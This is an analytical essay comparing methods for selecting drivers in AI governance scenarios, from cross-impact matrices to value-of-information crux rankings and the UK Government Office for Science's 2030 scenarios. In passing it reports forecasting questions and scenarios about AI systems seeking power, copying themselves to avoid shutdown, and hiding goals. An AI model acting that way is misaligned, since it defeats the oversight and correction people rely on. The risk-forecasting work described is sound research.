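Few MICMAC studies cover AI governance. In *Futurology of Artificial Intelligence Governance in a Smart Government*, Shokri, Rezaeian and Keramati took their variables from a literature review and found that transparency, data protection, ethical considerations, risk management and sustainability drive AI governance. For a government deciding how to regulate, most of these are part of what it has to decide rather than forces that drive the decision.

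*Futures Studies on Artificial Intelligence Development in Iran* (Mohebbi and Torfi, 2025), which looks ahead to 2035, covers governance less directly but documents its method better. Mohebbi and Torfi recruited twelve experts: three academics and nine professionals from the public and private sectors. The experts rated 25 candidate drivers for importance and uncertainty on five-point scales, and the twelve drivers that averaged above the midpoint on both went into a 12 × 12 matrix. Legal and ethical frameworks, international cooperation and public acceptance did not qualify, so the study has limited value for a question about governance.

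Mohebbi and Torfi chose six key drivers from MICMAC's map. Two were driving variables: the observatories and accelerators that support technology firms, and the challenges of "technological singularity". The other four (government policy and support, advanced infrastructure and data, geopolitics, and the use of AI in priority industries) were high on both influence and dependence. The map shows direct influence and dependence, so the multiplication that MICMAC is named for seems not to have affected the choice.

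The matrix was also very full. Excluding the diagonal, where each driver is paired with itself, the experts saw no effect in only ten of the 132 pairs, and they gave 51 pairs the top score of 3. When nearly every driver affects nearly every other, differences between the row sums mostly reflect how generously people scored. Readers could reasonably doubt that startup accelerators drive the system more cleanly than government policy does, and a fuller account of the experts' reasons would be more convincing than the map.

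The influence scores also don't measure uncertainty. Chips could have the highest score in the matrix even if everyone knew how many chips factories would produce until 2030, but then they couldn't serve as an axis. Mohebbi and Torfi screened for uncertainty before they filled in the matrix, which removes any driver that is influential but predictable, along with its effects on the other drivers. International sanctions failed the screening, perhaps because the experts expected them to continue, yet they reappear later as part of the worst outcome for geopolitics. It seems better to put important drivers in the matrix whether or not they are uncertain, and to use uncertainty only when choosing the axes.

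### Cross-impact balances

MICMAC records how strongly one driver affects another but not in which direction. A score of 2 for the effect of regulation on chips could mean that strict rules reduce the supply or that they increase it, for instance because a government that licenses AI also pays for chip factories. Cross-impact balances, a method Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, also record the direction. Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes how analysts give each driver several possible states and score how strongly each state promotes or inhibits every state of the other drivers.

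A computer can then test any combination of states. Write zᵢ for the state of driver i in the combination, and C(zᵢ, l) for the score that this state gives to state l of driver j. The support for state l is the sum over all the other drivers:

support(j, l) = Σ C(zᵢ, l), for every i other than j

A combination is consistent if each driver is in the state that gets the most support from the other drivers, or is tied for the most.

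Suppose each driver in the example has two states, high and low, which allows 16 combinations. High chip supply gives fast AI progress a score of +3 and slow progress −3, and low supply does the reverse. The other links work the same way, with the strengths from the matrix, but strict regulation reduces chip supply. In the combination of high chip supply, fast progress, high concern and strict regulation, strict regulation fits because it scores +4 (1 from fast progress and 3 from high concern). But strict regulation gives high chip supply −2 and low supply +2, so high supply doesn't fit and the combination fails.

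The other 15 combinations also fail. If the computer keeps moving each driver to its best-supported state, the system cycles. Plentiful chips bring fast progress, then public concern and strict regulation, which makes chips scarce. Progress then slows, concern fades, regulation loosens and chips become plentiful again. If strict regulation increases the supply of chips instead, two of the 16 combinations are consistent, one with all four drivers high and one with all four low. MICMAC would give the same ranking whether strict regulation reduces or increases the supply.

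Where only those two combinations survive, the four drivers amount to a single axis, however high they scored for importance and uncertainty. The team can also fix one driver and see what happens to the rest. In the circular version, if foreign factories keep chips plentiful whatever regulators do, one consistent combination appears, with fast progress, high concern and strict regulation. The drivers to watch are therefore those whose state determines which combinations survive.

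Mohebbi and Torfi took this step too. They entered their six key drivers into the program ScenarioWizard. Five drivers had three possible states and one had two, giving 486 combinations, which the program reduced to four scenarios. These range from an "AI Vacuum", with weak government support and isolation from other countries, to an "AI Renaissance", in which every driver goes well.

A combination is consistent if the system could settle in it, but the world may not have settled by the date in the focal question. In 2030, AI governance may still be in the middle of a change, with strict laws on paper and chips still plentiful. A combination that fails the consistency check is therefore worth re-examining before the team discards it. Consistency also doesn't guarantee a believable story, since states that support one another in pairs can still be hard to explain together.

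### General morphological analysis

General morphological analysis is more permissive. The team again lists the drivers and their possible states, but asks only whether each pair of states could occur together. It then removes every combination that contains an incompatible pair.

In the example, a team might decide that scarce chips rule out fast progress and that high public concern rules out loose regulation. Each judgement removes four of the 16 combinations, and one combination falls under both, so morphological analysis would keep nine. Cross-impact balances left two or none. Morphological analysis keeps more because it drops a combination only when a judgement rules it out, whereas cross-impact balances keep a combination only if the other drivers support each driver's state.

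Compatibility works the same in both directions, so the method can show how much one driver restricts the others but not whether chips drive capability or capability drives chips. If chips are scarce, three of the nine combinations remain; if they are plentiful, six do. Capability, concern and regulation each also have one state that leaves three combinations and another that leaves six. The method therefore ranks all four drivers equally, and a team that wants two axes needs some other reason to choose them.

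Morphological analysis is probably the safest of the three methods when experts know little about causes, because people can often agree that two things can't both happen even if they disagree about what causes what. But it leaves more combinations, and the team has to choose among them by judgement.

### Asking a language model to fill in the matrix

All three methods require a lot of judgements. With n drivers, MICMAC needs n(n − 1) scores, which is 12 for four drivers, 132 for twelve and 600 for 25. Morphological analysis needs half as many pairs because direction doesn't matter, but the panel has to compare every state of one driver with every state of the other. Cross-impact balances need scores for both directions and all the states, so 15 drivers with three states each make 210 pairs with nine cells per pair, or 1,890 scores. At 30 seconds a score, a panel would need almost 16 hours.

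Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, gave a language model a task of exactly this size. Their preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, applies cross-impact balances to Germany's energy transition up to 2050. Gemini 3 Flash Preview played all five experts, who covered policy, technology, infrastructure, society and Europe. The experts were prompted to challenge one another and then agree on one answer for each item. They chose the 15 drivers and their states, then gave each cell a score from −3 to +3 and a confidence level from 1 to 5.

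Ross and Ross then ran 10,000 simulations, each with new scores drawn at random around the agreed ones. The standard deviation was 0.2 where the experts had been most confident and 1.5 where they had been least confident. The simulations also added random shocks to the matrix and to the support for individual states. Pairwise scores can't represent an effect that depends on two drivers at once, so the experts added one special rule under which fast permits do more for the electricity grid when public acceptance is also high.

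Another simulated panel, of ten stakeholders, was told to prefer paths that reach net zero by 2050, and picked one from the results. In that path, climate policy tightens in 2045. The timing came from a random draw rather than from the effects between the drivers, because the simulated experts had decided that policy should move between periods according to fixed probabilities.

Ross and Ross report no comparison with human experts, so their study gives no figure for agreement or error. They do publish the full transcripts, more than 250,000 words in all, so anyone who doubts a score can look up the reasoning behind it. The random shocks are a limited check because they change each cell independently. If a model's account of German politics is wrong, the related errors would probably appear in many cells at once, and independent shocks would not reveal them.

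Tests of language models on other expert judgements, mostly about cybersecurity, have had mixed results. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) compared simulated panels with human ones on estimates of cyber risk. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one human panel's by 5.0 percentage points on average, less than the two human panels differed from each other. On one task, though, the models estimated 51–61% and the humans 30–39%. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models rated risks 1.66 points lower on average than human experts. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts in Security* (2026) reports that models playing security experts often changed their answers between runs and matched the human experts only weakly, though the six humans also disagreed widely among themselves.

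Some of these errors would do more damage than others in a cross-impact matrix. If a model scores every cell half a point too low, every row sum falls by the same amount and every state of a driver loses the same support, so neither MICMAC's direct ranking nor the list of consistent combinations changes. Answers that vary from run to run are more harmful because they move some cells relative to others. A team could have the model fill in the matrix several times and ask human experts to decide the scores for the cells that change most. It could also have the experts score 100 randomly chosen cells without seeing the model's answers. At 30 seconds per cell, this would take less than an hour, and it would provide the measure of error that Ross and Ross's study lacks.

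## Ranking drivers by how much they would change a forecast

Some forecasters ask how much the answer to a smaller question, called a crux, would change the probability they give to a larger one, called the ultimate question. The value of information (VOI) of a crux is the amount by which they expect its answer to reduce their uncertainty about the ultimate question. This measure is more definite than an importance score of 4 out of 5 or an influence of 12 in a cross-impact matrix. Neither of those numbers has a unit, so it is hard to say what would make them wrong.

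### How to calculate the value of information

Suppose the ultimate question is whether the United States will license frontier AI developers by the end of 2030, and a forecaster gives this a 20% chance. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) One crux is whether a party that favours licensing wins control of Congress in 2028. Another is whether an AI system causes an accident that kills more than 1,000 people by the end of 2028. The formula for the value of each is:

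VOI = H(p) − qH(p₁) − (1 − q)H(p₀)

- p is the current probability of a yes to the ultimate question, here 0.20.
- q is the probability of a yes to the crux.
- p₁ is what the forecast would become after a yes to the crux, and p₀ is what it would become after a no.
- H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits: H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x). It is 0 when x is 0 or 1, and it peaks at 1 bit when x is 0.5.

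The formula takes the forecaster's present uncertainty and subtracts the uncertainty they expect to have after learning the answer to the crux. The four probabilities must satisfy p = qp₁ + (1 − q)p₀, so p, q and p₁ determine p₀.

| | Election | Accident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a yes (q) | 50% | 2% |
| Forecast after a yes (p₁) | 30% | 90% |
| Forecast after a no (p₀) | 10% | 18.6% |
| Uncertainty now | 0.722 bits | 0.722 bits |
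| Expected uncertainty afterwards | 0.675 bits | 0.688 bits |
| Value of information | 0.047 bits | 0.034 bits |

The election ranks above the accident because it changes the forecast by 10 percentage points whoever wins. The accident would raise the forecast by 70 points, but it probably won't happen, and its absence lowers the forecast by only 1.4 points.

Small changes in the estimates can change the order, though. If the forecaster gave the accident a 3% chance instead of 2%, it would be worth 0.052 bits and rank first. Hardly anyone can reliably tell a 2% chance from a 3% chance, so rankings of rare events are less precise than the decimals make them look.

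VOI combines the importance and uncertainty that a panel scores on a grid. It is zero if the forecaster already knows how the crux will turn out (q is 0 or 1) or if the forecast would be the same either way (p₁ = p₀). This settles how to combine the two, but only once the team has chosen entropy as its measure. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) warn in *CruxBench* that different measures of a question's usefulness can rank the same questions differently. In the example, the election and the accident tie if the team instead uses the expected squared change in the forecast, which is exactly 0.01 for both.

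VOI also doesn't measure how bad an outcome would be, so a government may still want a scenario about the accident even though the election ranks higher.

### The version in Conditional Trees

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, calculate the same quantity from the size of the change in the forecast. They work at the Forecasting Research Institute, a research group that studies how to make forecasts more accurate and more useful. With U for the ultimate event, c for a yes to the crux and ¬c for a no, their measure is:

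VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c) ‖ P(U)) + P(¬c) × KL(P(U|¬c) ‖ P(U))

P(U|c) is the probability of U after a yes to the crux. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another:

KL(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

For the election, the divergence is 0.041 bits after a yes and 0.053 bits after a no. The average is 0.047 bits, the same as before.

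The two versions always agree on average, but they can differ for a single answer. A yes to the election crux moves the forecast from 20% to 30%, which is closer to 50%, so the forecaster's entropy rises by 0.159 bits even though they have learned something. (A footnote in *Conditional Trees* treats the two measures as equal for a single answer, which is a slip.)

A forecaster who is nearly certain has little uncertainty to remove, so all their cruxes have a low VOI in bits. McCaslin and colleagues therefore divide VOI by H(P(U)), the VOI of a perfectly reliable answer to the ultimate question, and call the result the percentage of maximum. For the 20% forecaster, the election scores 6.5% and the accident 4.7%.

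### What the interviews produced

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 24 people for about an hour each: 21 experts on AI or related fields and three superforecasters, generalists with an unusually accurate forecasting record. The ultimate question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as the world's population falling below 5,000. Each interviewee gave a probability for this and then usually named events that would raise it a lot. The events had to have at least a 10% chance of happening by a set date, such as 2030, 2050 or 2070.

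The researchers turned these ideas into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the team used their answers, among other criteria, to pick a shortlist. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. Eleven experts who were worried about AI each rated some of the same questions. On average, the superforecasters gave extinction a 0.25% chance and the experts gave it 16.8%.

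The next table shows some of the top-rated questions for each group, with ratings as percentages of the maximum. Alignment here means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI with broadly human-level abilities.

| Question | Date | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI kills more than a million people and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
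| AI systems shut many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI spending is high, alignment is hard and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
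| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

The superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Of the 13 interview questions that they rated in full, nine scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

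The comparison favours the interview questions because the same superforecasters had helped to pick most of them for their value, whereas the researchers picked the popular questions for the number of people who had answered them. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that people who deliberately look for informative questions should find better ones. Still, a planner can learn from the comparison that public interest is a poor guide to what matters. For example, the question of whether a language model would beat a top chess player drew plenty of forecasts on Manifold but scored 0.00%.

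Both numbers in the ninefold comparison are small. The interview questions for 2030 averaged 1.2% of the maximum, so answering a typical one would barely reduce uncertainty about extinction.

### One forecaster can decide the ranking

The evidence that the interviews produced better questions is much stronger than the evidence for the ranking of the questions. After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference between any two questions in either group's ratings.

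The superforecasters' top question for 2030, about AI systems shutting people out, ranks first because of one forecaster. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance but said it would raise their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, which comes to 25% of the maximum. The other seven averaged about 0.5% of the maximum. McCaslin and colleagues keep the outlier because, in such a small group, one unusual opinion may represent a real faction. That seems fair, but a team that built its scenarios on this question would be relying on one person's guess about an unlikely event.

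The same person had scored the same question at 1.8% in the one-minute round two months earlier. Across the 2030 questions, the correlation between the superforecasters' one-minute and 20-minute ratings was 0.03, or practically zero. A few of the questions had changed in the meantime, and 20 minutes of thought ought to change some answers, but a correlation this low means that the quick ratings were almost useless as a filter for 2030. (For the later dates it was 0.99, though it was much lower for the questions other than the top one, which a single outlier dominated in both rounds.)

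The filter worked no better for the experts. The team had drawn up the shortlist using ratings from colleagues who knew the experts' views well, but for 2030 those ratings correlated negatively with the experts' own. The team had also included a question chosen at random from the bottom half of the list, about whether AI systems would buy goods and services on their own, and the experts ranked it second for 2030. Some of the discarded questions would probably have done better than those the team kept.

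### Different people have different cruxes

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a related adversarial collaboration that the institute ran in April and May 2023, in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why. Eleven participants were concerned about AI and eleven, mostly superforecasters, were sceptical. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for cruxes that would have answers by 2030. The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation.

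The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, so neither side persuaded the other. Their best cruxes were also mostly different. The concerned participants would learn most from questions about alignment and alignment research, and the sceptics from the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, though often discussed, were weak cruxes for both groups.

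Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a fairly good crux for each side, each with a 20% chance of a yes. A concerned participant who starts at 25% would move to 6.2% after a yes and 29.7% after a no. A sceptic who starts at 1% would move to 3.37% after a yes and 0.41% after a no. By the formula above, the concerned participant's crux is worth 0.042 bits and the sceptic's 0.0075 bits. As a share of the maximum, however, the sceptic's is worth more, at about 9% compared with 5%. If a team averaged its members' results in bits, the least certain members would therefore have the most influence on which drivers were chosen.

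The researchers also calculated the value of discrimination, which is how much the answer to a crux should reduce the disagreement between two people. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, the answer should narrow the gap by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

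A single group ranking can hide all this. In *Conditional Trees*, the experts' top question was whether aligned AGI would still not exist in 2070. A yes would make the average expert more worried but the average superforecaster less worried, perhaps because superforecasters would take it to mean that nobody had built AGI at all. A planning team with both kinds of people should rank the cruxes separately for each group before averaging.

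The two studies do not independently confirm each other, because all eight superforecasters in *Conditional Trees* had taken part in the adversarial collaboration, and the experts came from the collaboration's list of candidates. The answers also date mostly from 2023, so they are better evidence about the method than about what matters in AI now.

### Guesses that nobody can check

A forecaster who rates a crux makes two conditional forecasts, one in case the crux resolves yes and one in case it resolves no, and at most one of them can be checked against what happens. If the accident never happens, nobody will find out whether the 90% was right. If the ultimate question is about 2100, nobody will be able to check the other forecast for decades either.

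Conditional forecasts are also hard to make. McCaslin and colleagues report that their forecasters often began with probabilities that contradicted one another. For example, a forecaster who gives extinction a 1% chance can't also give a crux a 20% chance of happening and put the chance of extinction at 10% if it does, because 20% of 10% is already 2%. The survey software flagged such errors and had forecasters revise their answers, which made the numbers consistent but not necessarily accurate.

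McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the same people again once the 2030 questions have answers, to see whether their forecasts change as they predicted. This would be a useful test of whether people can predict their own reactions, but not of whether they are right about AI.

The ranking also depends on the choice of ultimate question. In the adversarial collaboration, the groups were far apart on existential catastrophe by 2100. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. For a question about governance in 2030, the ranking could be completely different from the table above. An election that decides who writes AI law might change that forecast a great deal, even if it barely changes a forecast of extinction. A planner can use the method from these studies but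 shouldn't reuse their list of cruxes. Choosing a nearer date also lets the team find out within a few years how accurate its forecasts were.

### CruxBench: letting a market do the updating

Dai and colleagues observe how a prediction market reacts instead of asking people how they would react. In a prediction market, people bet on events, and the price of a bet that pays one dollar if an event happens is roughly the market's probability for it. The study used 293 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket, leaving out sports, cryptocurrency and the weather. For each question, eight language models were given up to ten news articles, and each was asked for one crux that would have an answer within a particular 30-day period.

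Another model then looked up whether and when each crux had an answer. The researchers scored each crux by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the average price in the 24 hours before the answer and the average in the 24 hours after it. A crux without a clear answer scored zero. They compared the models' scores with the average score for a moment chosen at random from the same period and with the highest score available with hindsight.

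| | Average score (bits) |
| --- | --- |
| Best moment in hindsight | 0.129 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 |
| Five weaker models | 0.009 to 0.012 |
| Random moment | 0.007 |

A market at 50% scores 0.007 bits if it moves by about 5 percentage points, and 0.016 bits if it moves by about 7.5. Only the three frontier models did significantly better than random timing, and Dai and colleagues did not correct those tests for the number of models. The hindsight figure is not a realistic target because some of the largest moves came from events nobody could have predicted.

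The models' scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. This is a strong correlation, but it is based on eight models whose confidence intervals overlap heavily. More capable future models may well generate better cruxes, but the design can't easily test the newest models because their training data may include the outcomes.

A price can also move because of unrelated news within the two days, and that movement counts towards the score. The random baseline, which gives a rough idea of how much this adds, is almost half the best model's score. Dai and colleagues therefore rate each model on all its cruxes together and warn against reading a single score as the value of that crux. Their method tests who is good at finding cruxes, so a planner can't use it to rank the drivers on a list.

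Markets also react before official answers arrive. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, one Polymarket question was whether any of the jewels would be returned by 31 December. Claude Opus 4.6's crux was whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The police arrested two people on 25 October and the market moved, so Claude's crux scored 0.135 bits. DeepSeek's scored only 0.002 because the charges came four days later, when traders already expected them. A driver that changes gradually, such as public opinion about AI, might never make the price jump and could score close to zero however much it mattered.

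Dai and colleagues also tested whether the cruxes improved forecasts by giving three other models the answer to each crux and asking them to forecast the original question. With the cruxes from Claude Opus 4.6, the average squared error of the forecasts fell from 0.198 to 0.176. GPT-5.4's cruxes helped much less, apparently because many of the high-scoring ones were about announcements and stated intentions, which moved the market but were little help in predicting the outcome. In AI governance, too, a minister's promise to regulate is probably weaker evidence than a published bill.

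### Can a model name its own cruxes?

A planner who wants a quick list of drivers can ask a language model what its forecast depends on. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the model's answer matches what its forecasts actually depend on. The paper defines a crux as a factual question that is answered differently across a model's repeated forecasts and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. If every forecast assumes that an airline has enough cash, its cash is not a crux, even if each forecast discusses it at length.

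They used 59 college basketball games and 15 Metaculus questions. For each one, they asked a model to predict the cruxes. They also generated many separate forecasts, compared them in pairs and listed the facts on which the forecasts disagreed. They then pooled up to 25 predicted cruxes with up to 25 discovered this way, grouped those that meant the same thing, and counted the groups that contained both kinds.

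For basketball, 13.4% of the groups contained both predicted and discovered cruxes, compared with 39.2% after randomly shuffling those two labels among the same cruxes. For Metaculus, the figures were 39.9% and 70.9%. The predicted cruxes therefore matched the discovered ones less often than if both had been drawn at random from the same pool. In one game, the model predicted that free throws might be decisive, but its forecasts differed on how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier match.

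Extracting the cruxes from a single finished forecast worked better. For basketball, the overlap was 18.8%, compared with 25.1% for the shuffle. On Metaculus, the overlap was about what the shuffle would give. But one basketball forecast yielded only 28.6% of the cruxes found by comparing many forecasts.

The size of the gap is uncertain. The main tests used small models, and on Metaculus the model that predicted the cruxes didn't have the web pages that the forecasts used. Reber and colleagues also count every crux equally, so the cruxes that the models missed may be mostly trivial. In basketball, though, the model had all the reports that the forecasts used, and the gap remained.

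A driver can also have a high value of information when forecasts agree on its probability. If every forecast gives a US–China treaty a 50% chance, learning whether there will be a treaty could still be more valuable than learning about anything else on the list. A team that uses a model to find drivers should generate a dozen or so full forecasts, collect the points on which they differ, and separately look for uncertainties that all of them share.

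### From a driver to a crux and back

A driver has a range of possible outcomes, while a crux in these studies is a yes-or-no question with a date. For example, US–China cooperation is a driver, and "Will the United States and China have a treaty with inspections by the end of 2028?" is a crux based on it. In their interviews, McCaslin and colleagues often asked first about the main driving forces behind the risk and then about specific events. Their question writers then set thresholds and dates so that nobody could dispute the answer later.

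The choice of question can change where the driver ranks. In the invented licensing example, suppose cooperation has three possible outcomes by the end of 2028: a treaty (20% likely), a hotline (50%) or an open race (30%). The chance of US licensing would be 45% with a treaty, 16% with a hotline and 10% with an open race, so the weighted average is again 20%.

| Crux | Chance of a yes | Forecast after a yes | Forecast after a no | VOI |
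| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will there be a treaty? | 20% | 45% | 13.8% | 0.061 bits |
| Will there be an open race? | 30% | 10% | 24.3% | 0.021 bits |

The election was worth 0.047 bits, so cooperation ranks above it if the team asks about a treaty and below it if the team asks about a race. Learning which of the three outcomes occurs would be worth 0.066 bits. No yes-or-no question about them can be worth more, because its answer contains only part of that information. A team that wants to rank drivers can avoid the problem by asking panellists for a forecast under each outcome and extending the formula to all of them:

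VOI = H(p) − Σ qₖH(pₖ)

Here qₖ is the probability of outcome k and pₖ is the forecast if it occurs. This method takes more work than a panel vote on importance and uncertainty, so it makes most sense for the five or ten drivers that remain after a first vote.

An analyst can turn a crux back into a driver by asking what would produce a yes or a no, then describing the extremes that this force could reach. Some cruxes combine several drivers, which need separate places on the list. The one about high spending, hard alignment and inattentive politicians combines three. Others have no driver behind them. One highly informative crux for both groups in the adversarial collaboration was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think it was informative probably because a change of mind would mean that surprising new evidence had appeared. Such a crux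 can be a good signpost, but it would make a poor axis because the opinions mostly reflect the evidence rather than cause the outcome.

The two most valuable cruxes may also be nearly the same. For example, a second crux about whether the party that favours licensing wins the Senate might be worth almost 0.047 bits by itself but very little to someone who already knows who controls Congress. The team should therefore choose the best crux first and then work out how much each of the others would add.

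McCaslin and colleagues did something similar by asking seven superforecasters about all 16 combinations of answers to four top questions. On average, the forecasters gave a 2.8% chance that experts would consider extinction-level pathogens feasible and that AI would also kill a million people without an effective response. Together, these would raise their average forecast of extinction from 0.94% to 6.2%. (The starting figure was higher than in the main survey because two of the seven had raised their forecasts since.)

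## Which drivers AI governance scenarios have put first

Organisations that publish AI scenarios rarely calculate anything like the value of information or publish the scores behind their choice of drivers. The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) is the most useful case because it has written two sets of scenarios for the same year, 2030, and explained how it made both. The sets cover the future of AI in general, and some of their drivers concern governance, such as how far countries cooperate.

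### How GO-Science chose its first five drivers

GO-Science built its first set quickly in 2023 to feed into the AI Safety Summit that the UK held that November. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) carries the date January 2024, but the office didn't publish it until April 2025. More than 70 experts from industry, academia and government contributed. The process had four stages:

1. Desk research and expert workshops produced an initial list of 27 smaller uncertainties, such as how easily people can interpret a model's workings. The team clustered these into five drivers: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitical context.
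2. The team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each driver, which gives 32 combinations.
3. It compared every outcome with every other, as in morphological analysis, and removed the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent. Thirteen remained.
4. Experts voted on the 13 to help choose five that were diverse and interesting, and the team wrote these up as stories.

The only vote in the office's account of its method, in stage four, was on whole scenarios rather than individual drivers. The office calls its five drivers important and highly uncertain, but it gives no scores for importance or uncertainty and doesn't say how close any other driver came to making the list. Readers can't tell whether geopolitics barely qualified or everyone ranked it first. They also can't run the checks that a table of scores would allow, such as trying a different scoring rule.

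The Government Office for Science was more open about what it left out for being too certain. It listed four developments that it expected in most futures: frontier models would keep improving for a few years, a few companies would stay at or near the frontier, AI would worsen existing harms such as disinformation, and machine learning would spread further into online services. These are close to Wack's predetermined elements. In the 2026 edition, the office uses the position of the big technology companies as an example of something people expect to continue but that might not. Evidently, a development treated as certain can come to seem less certain within three years.

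GO-Science also paid the research company Thinks to discuss the scenarios with members of the public, who agreed that safety was a higher priority than capability. They were describing what they wanted, while a scenario team asks what the future depends on, so their view doesn't contradict the experts'. But if the question is how tightly governments will regulate, what voters want could itself be a driver.

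### What changed in 2026

The Government Office for Science replaced the set in June 2026, 14 months after publishing it. By then, the software tasks that the best models could complete about half the time had grown from roughly 4 minutes long in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, according to METR figures that the office quotes. ChatGPT had grown from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that, in the office's view, ended America's uncontested lead.

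The office reviewed its five drivers and decided that they still captured the main uncertainties, but made what it calls small adjustments after feedback from peer reviewers. It separated labour displacement from use, which brought the number of drivers to six. It moved constraints, such as shortages of compute and data, from the driver about ownership and access into capability. It also renamed some drivers, changing safety to security and use to adoption. The new edition follows the 2023 method, but the office reports no new vote on the drivers. It also reports no new shortlist, although six drivers with two extremes each allow 64 combinations instead of 32.

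Moving the constraints made it easier for a scenario to combine open models with scarce chips. In 2023, one end of the access axis combined control by big companies with a scarce supply of chips and data, and the other combined open models with a plentiful supply. In one of the 2026 scenarios, conflict disrupts the supply of chips, and businesses switch to open-weight models because these need less compute.

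The office also put misuse of AI under the driver about use in 2023 but malicious use under security in 2026, a change it doesn't mention in its list of adjustments. A world where AI systems behave exactly as their operators intend, but criminals use them for constant attacks, could have scored well on the security driver's 2023 predecessor but would score worse on the new driver.

The five new scenarios are:

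- **Slow Burn:** Progress slows after 2028, investors lose money, and AI disrupts less than people expected.
- **Open Frontier:** Progress also slows, but open-weight models almost catch up with closed ones. Many countries benefit, and so do attackers.
- **Augmented Growth:** AI can do most of the work that people do remotely, but humans continue to supervise most tasks. The UK's allies agree on safety standards.
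- **Transformation Economy:** AI has the same abilities as in Augmented Growth, but it replaces large numbers of workers, and two American companies control the leading systems.
- **Take-Off:** AI outperforms experts at almost every cognitive task. The United States and China race each other, and nobody notices in time that the leading system has hidden goals.

### The old and new scores

GO-Science scores every scenario from 1 to 5 on each driver. The scores describe the world in the scenario, so a 5 for capability means that AI is very capable there, not that capability is a very important driver. The table pairs each 2026 scenario with the first-edition scenario that GO-Science considers most similar, and shows the first-edition score before the arrow and the 2026 score after it.

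| Old scenario → new scenario | Capability | Access | Safety / security | Use / adoption | Cooperation | Labour displacement (new) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Disappoints → Slow Burn | 1 → 1 | 1 → 3 (2 in the annex) | 4 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 3 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" → Open Frontier | 3 → 1 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 | 3 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce → Transformation Economy | 4 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 3 → 5 | 1 → 1 | 4 |
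| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge → Take-Off | 5 → 5 | 1 → 2 | 4 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 5 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI (dropped) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | – |
| Augmented Growth (added) | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

Ten of the 20 scores in the four matched pairs changed. In an annex, the Government Office for Science explains six of these changes, but not the lower scores for capability and security in Transformation Economy or the changes to access and adoption in Take-Off. The annex also lists Slow Burn's access score as 2, while the scenario itself lists it as 3. This is probably an editing mistake, but it leaves unclear how open the models are in Slow Burn.

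The scales also changed between 2023 and 2026, so the changes don't show how the office thought the world had moved. In 2023, the low end of the capability axis was gradual improvement in systems that only respond to requests. In 2026, a score of 1 means AI that is substantially more capable than today's. Open Frontier scores 1 for capability, down from its predecessor's 3, even though AI writes nearly all code in that scenario. The lower score means that the scenario now represents a slowdown from a much faster trend.

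The largest change, from 4 to 1 for safety in Take-Off, is mostly the result of a merger. The office folded Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 1 for safety, into Take-Off, the successor to Knife Edge. Across the five original drivers, Take-Off's scores differ by a total of 5 points from those of Unpredictable Advanced AI and 6 points from those of Knife Edge, which the office lists as the nearest match.

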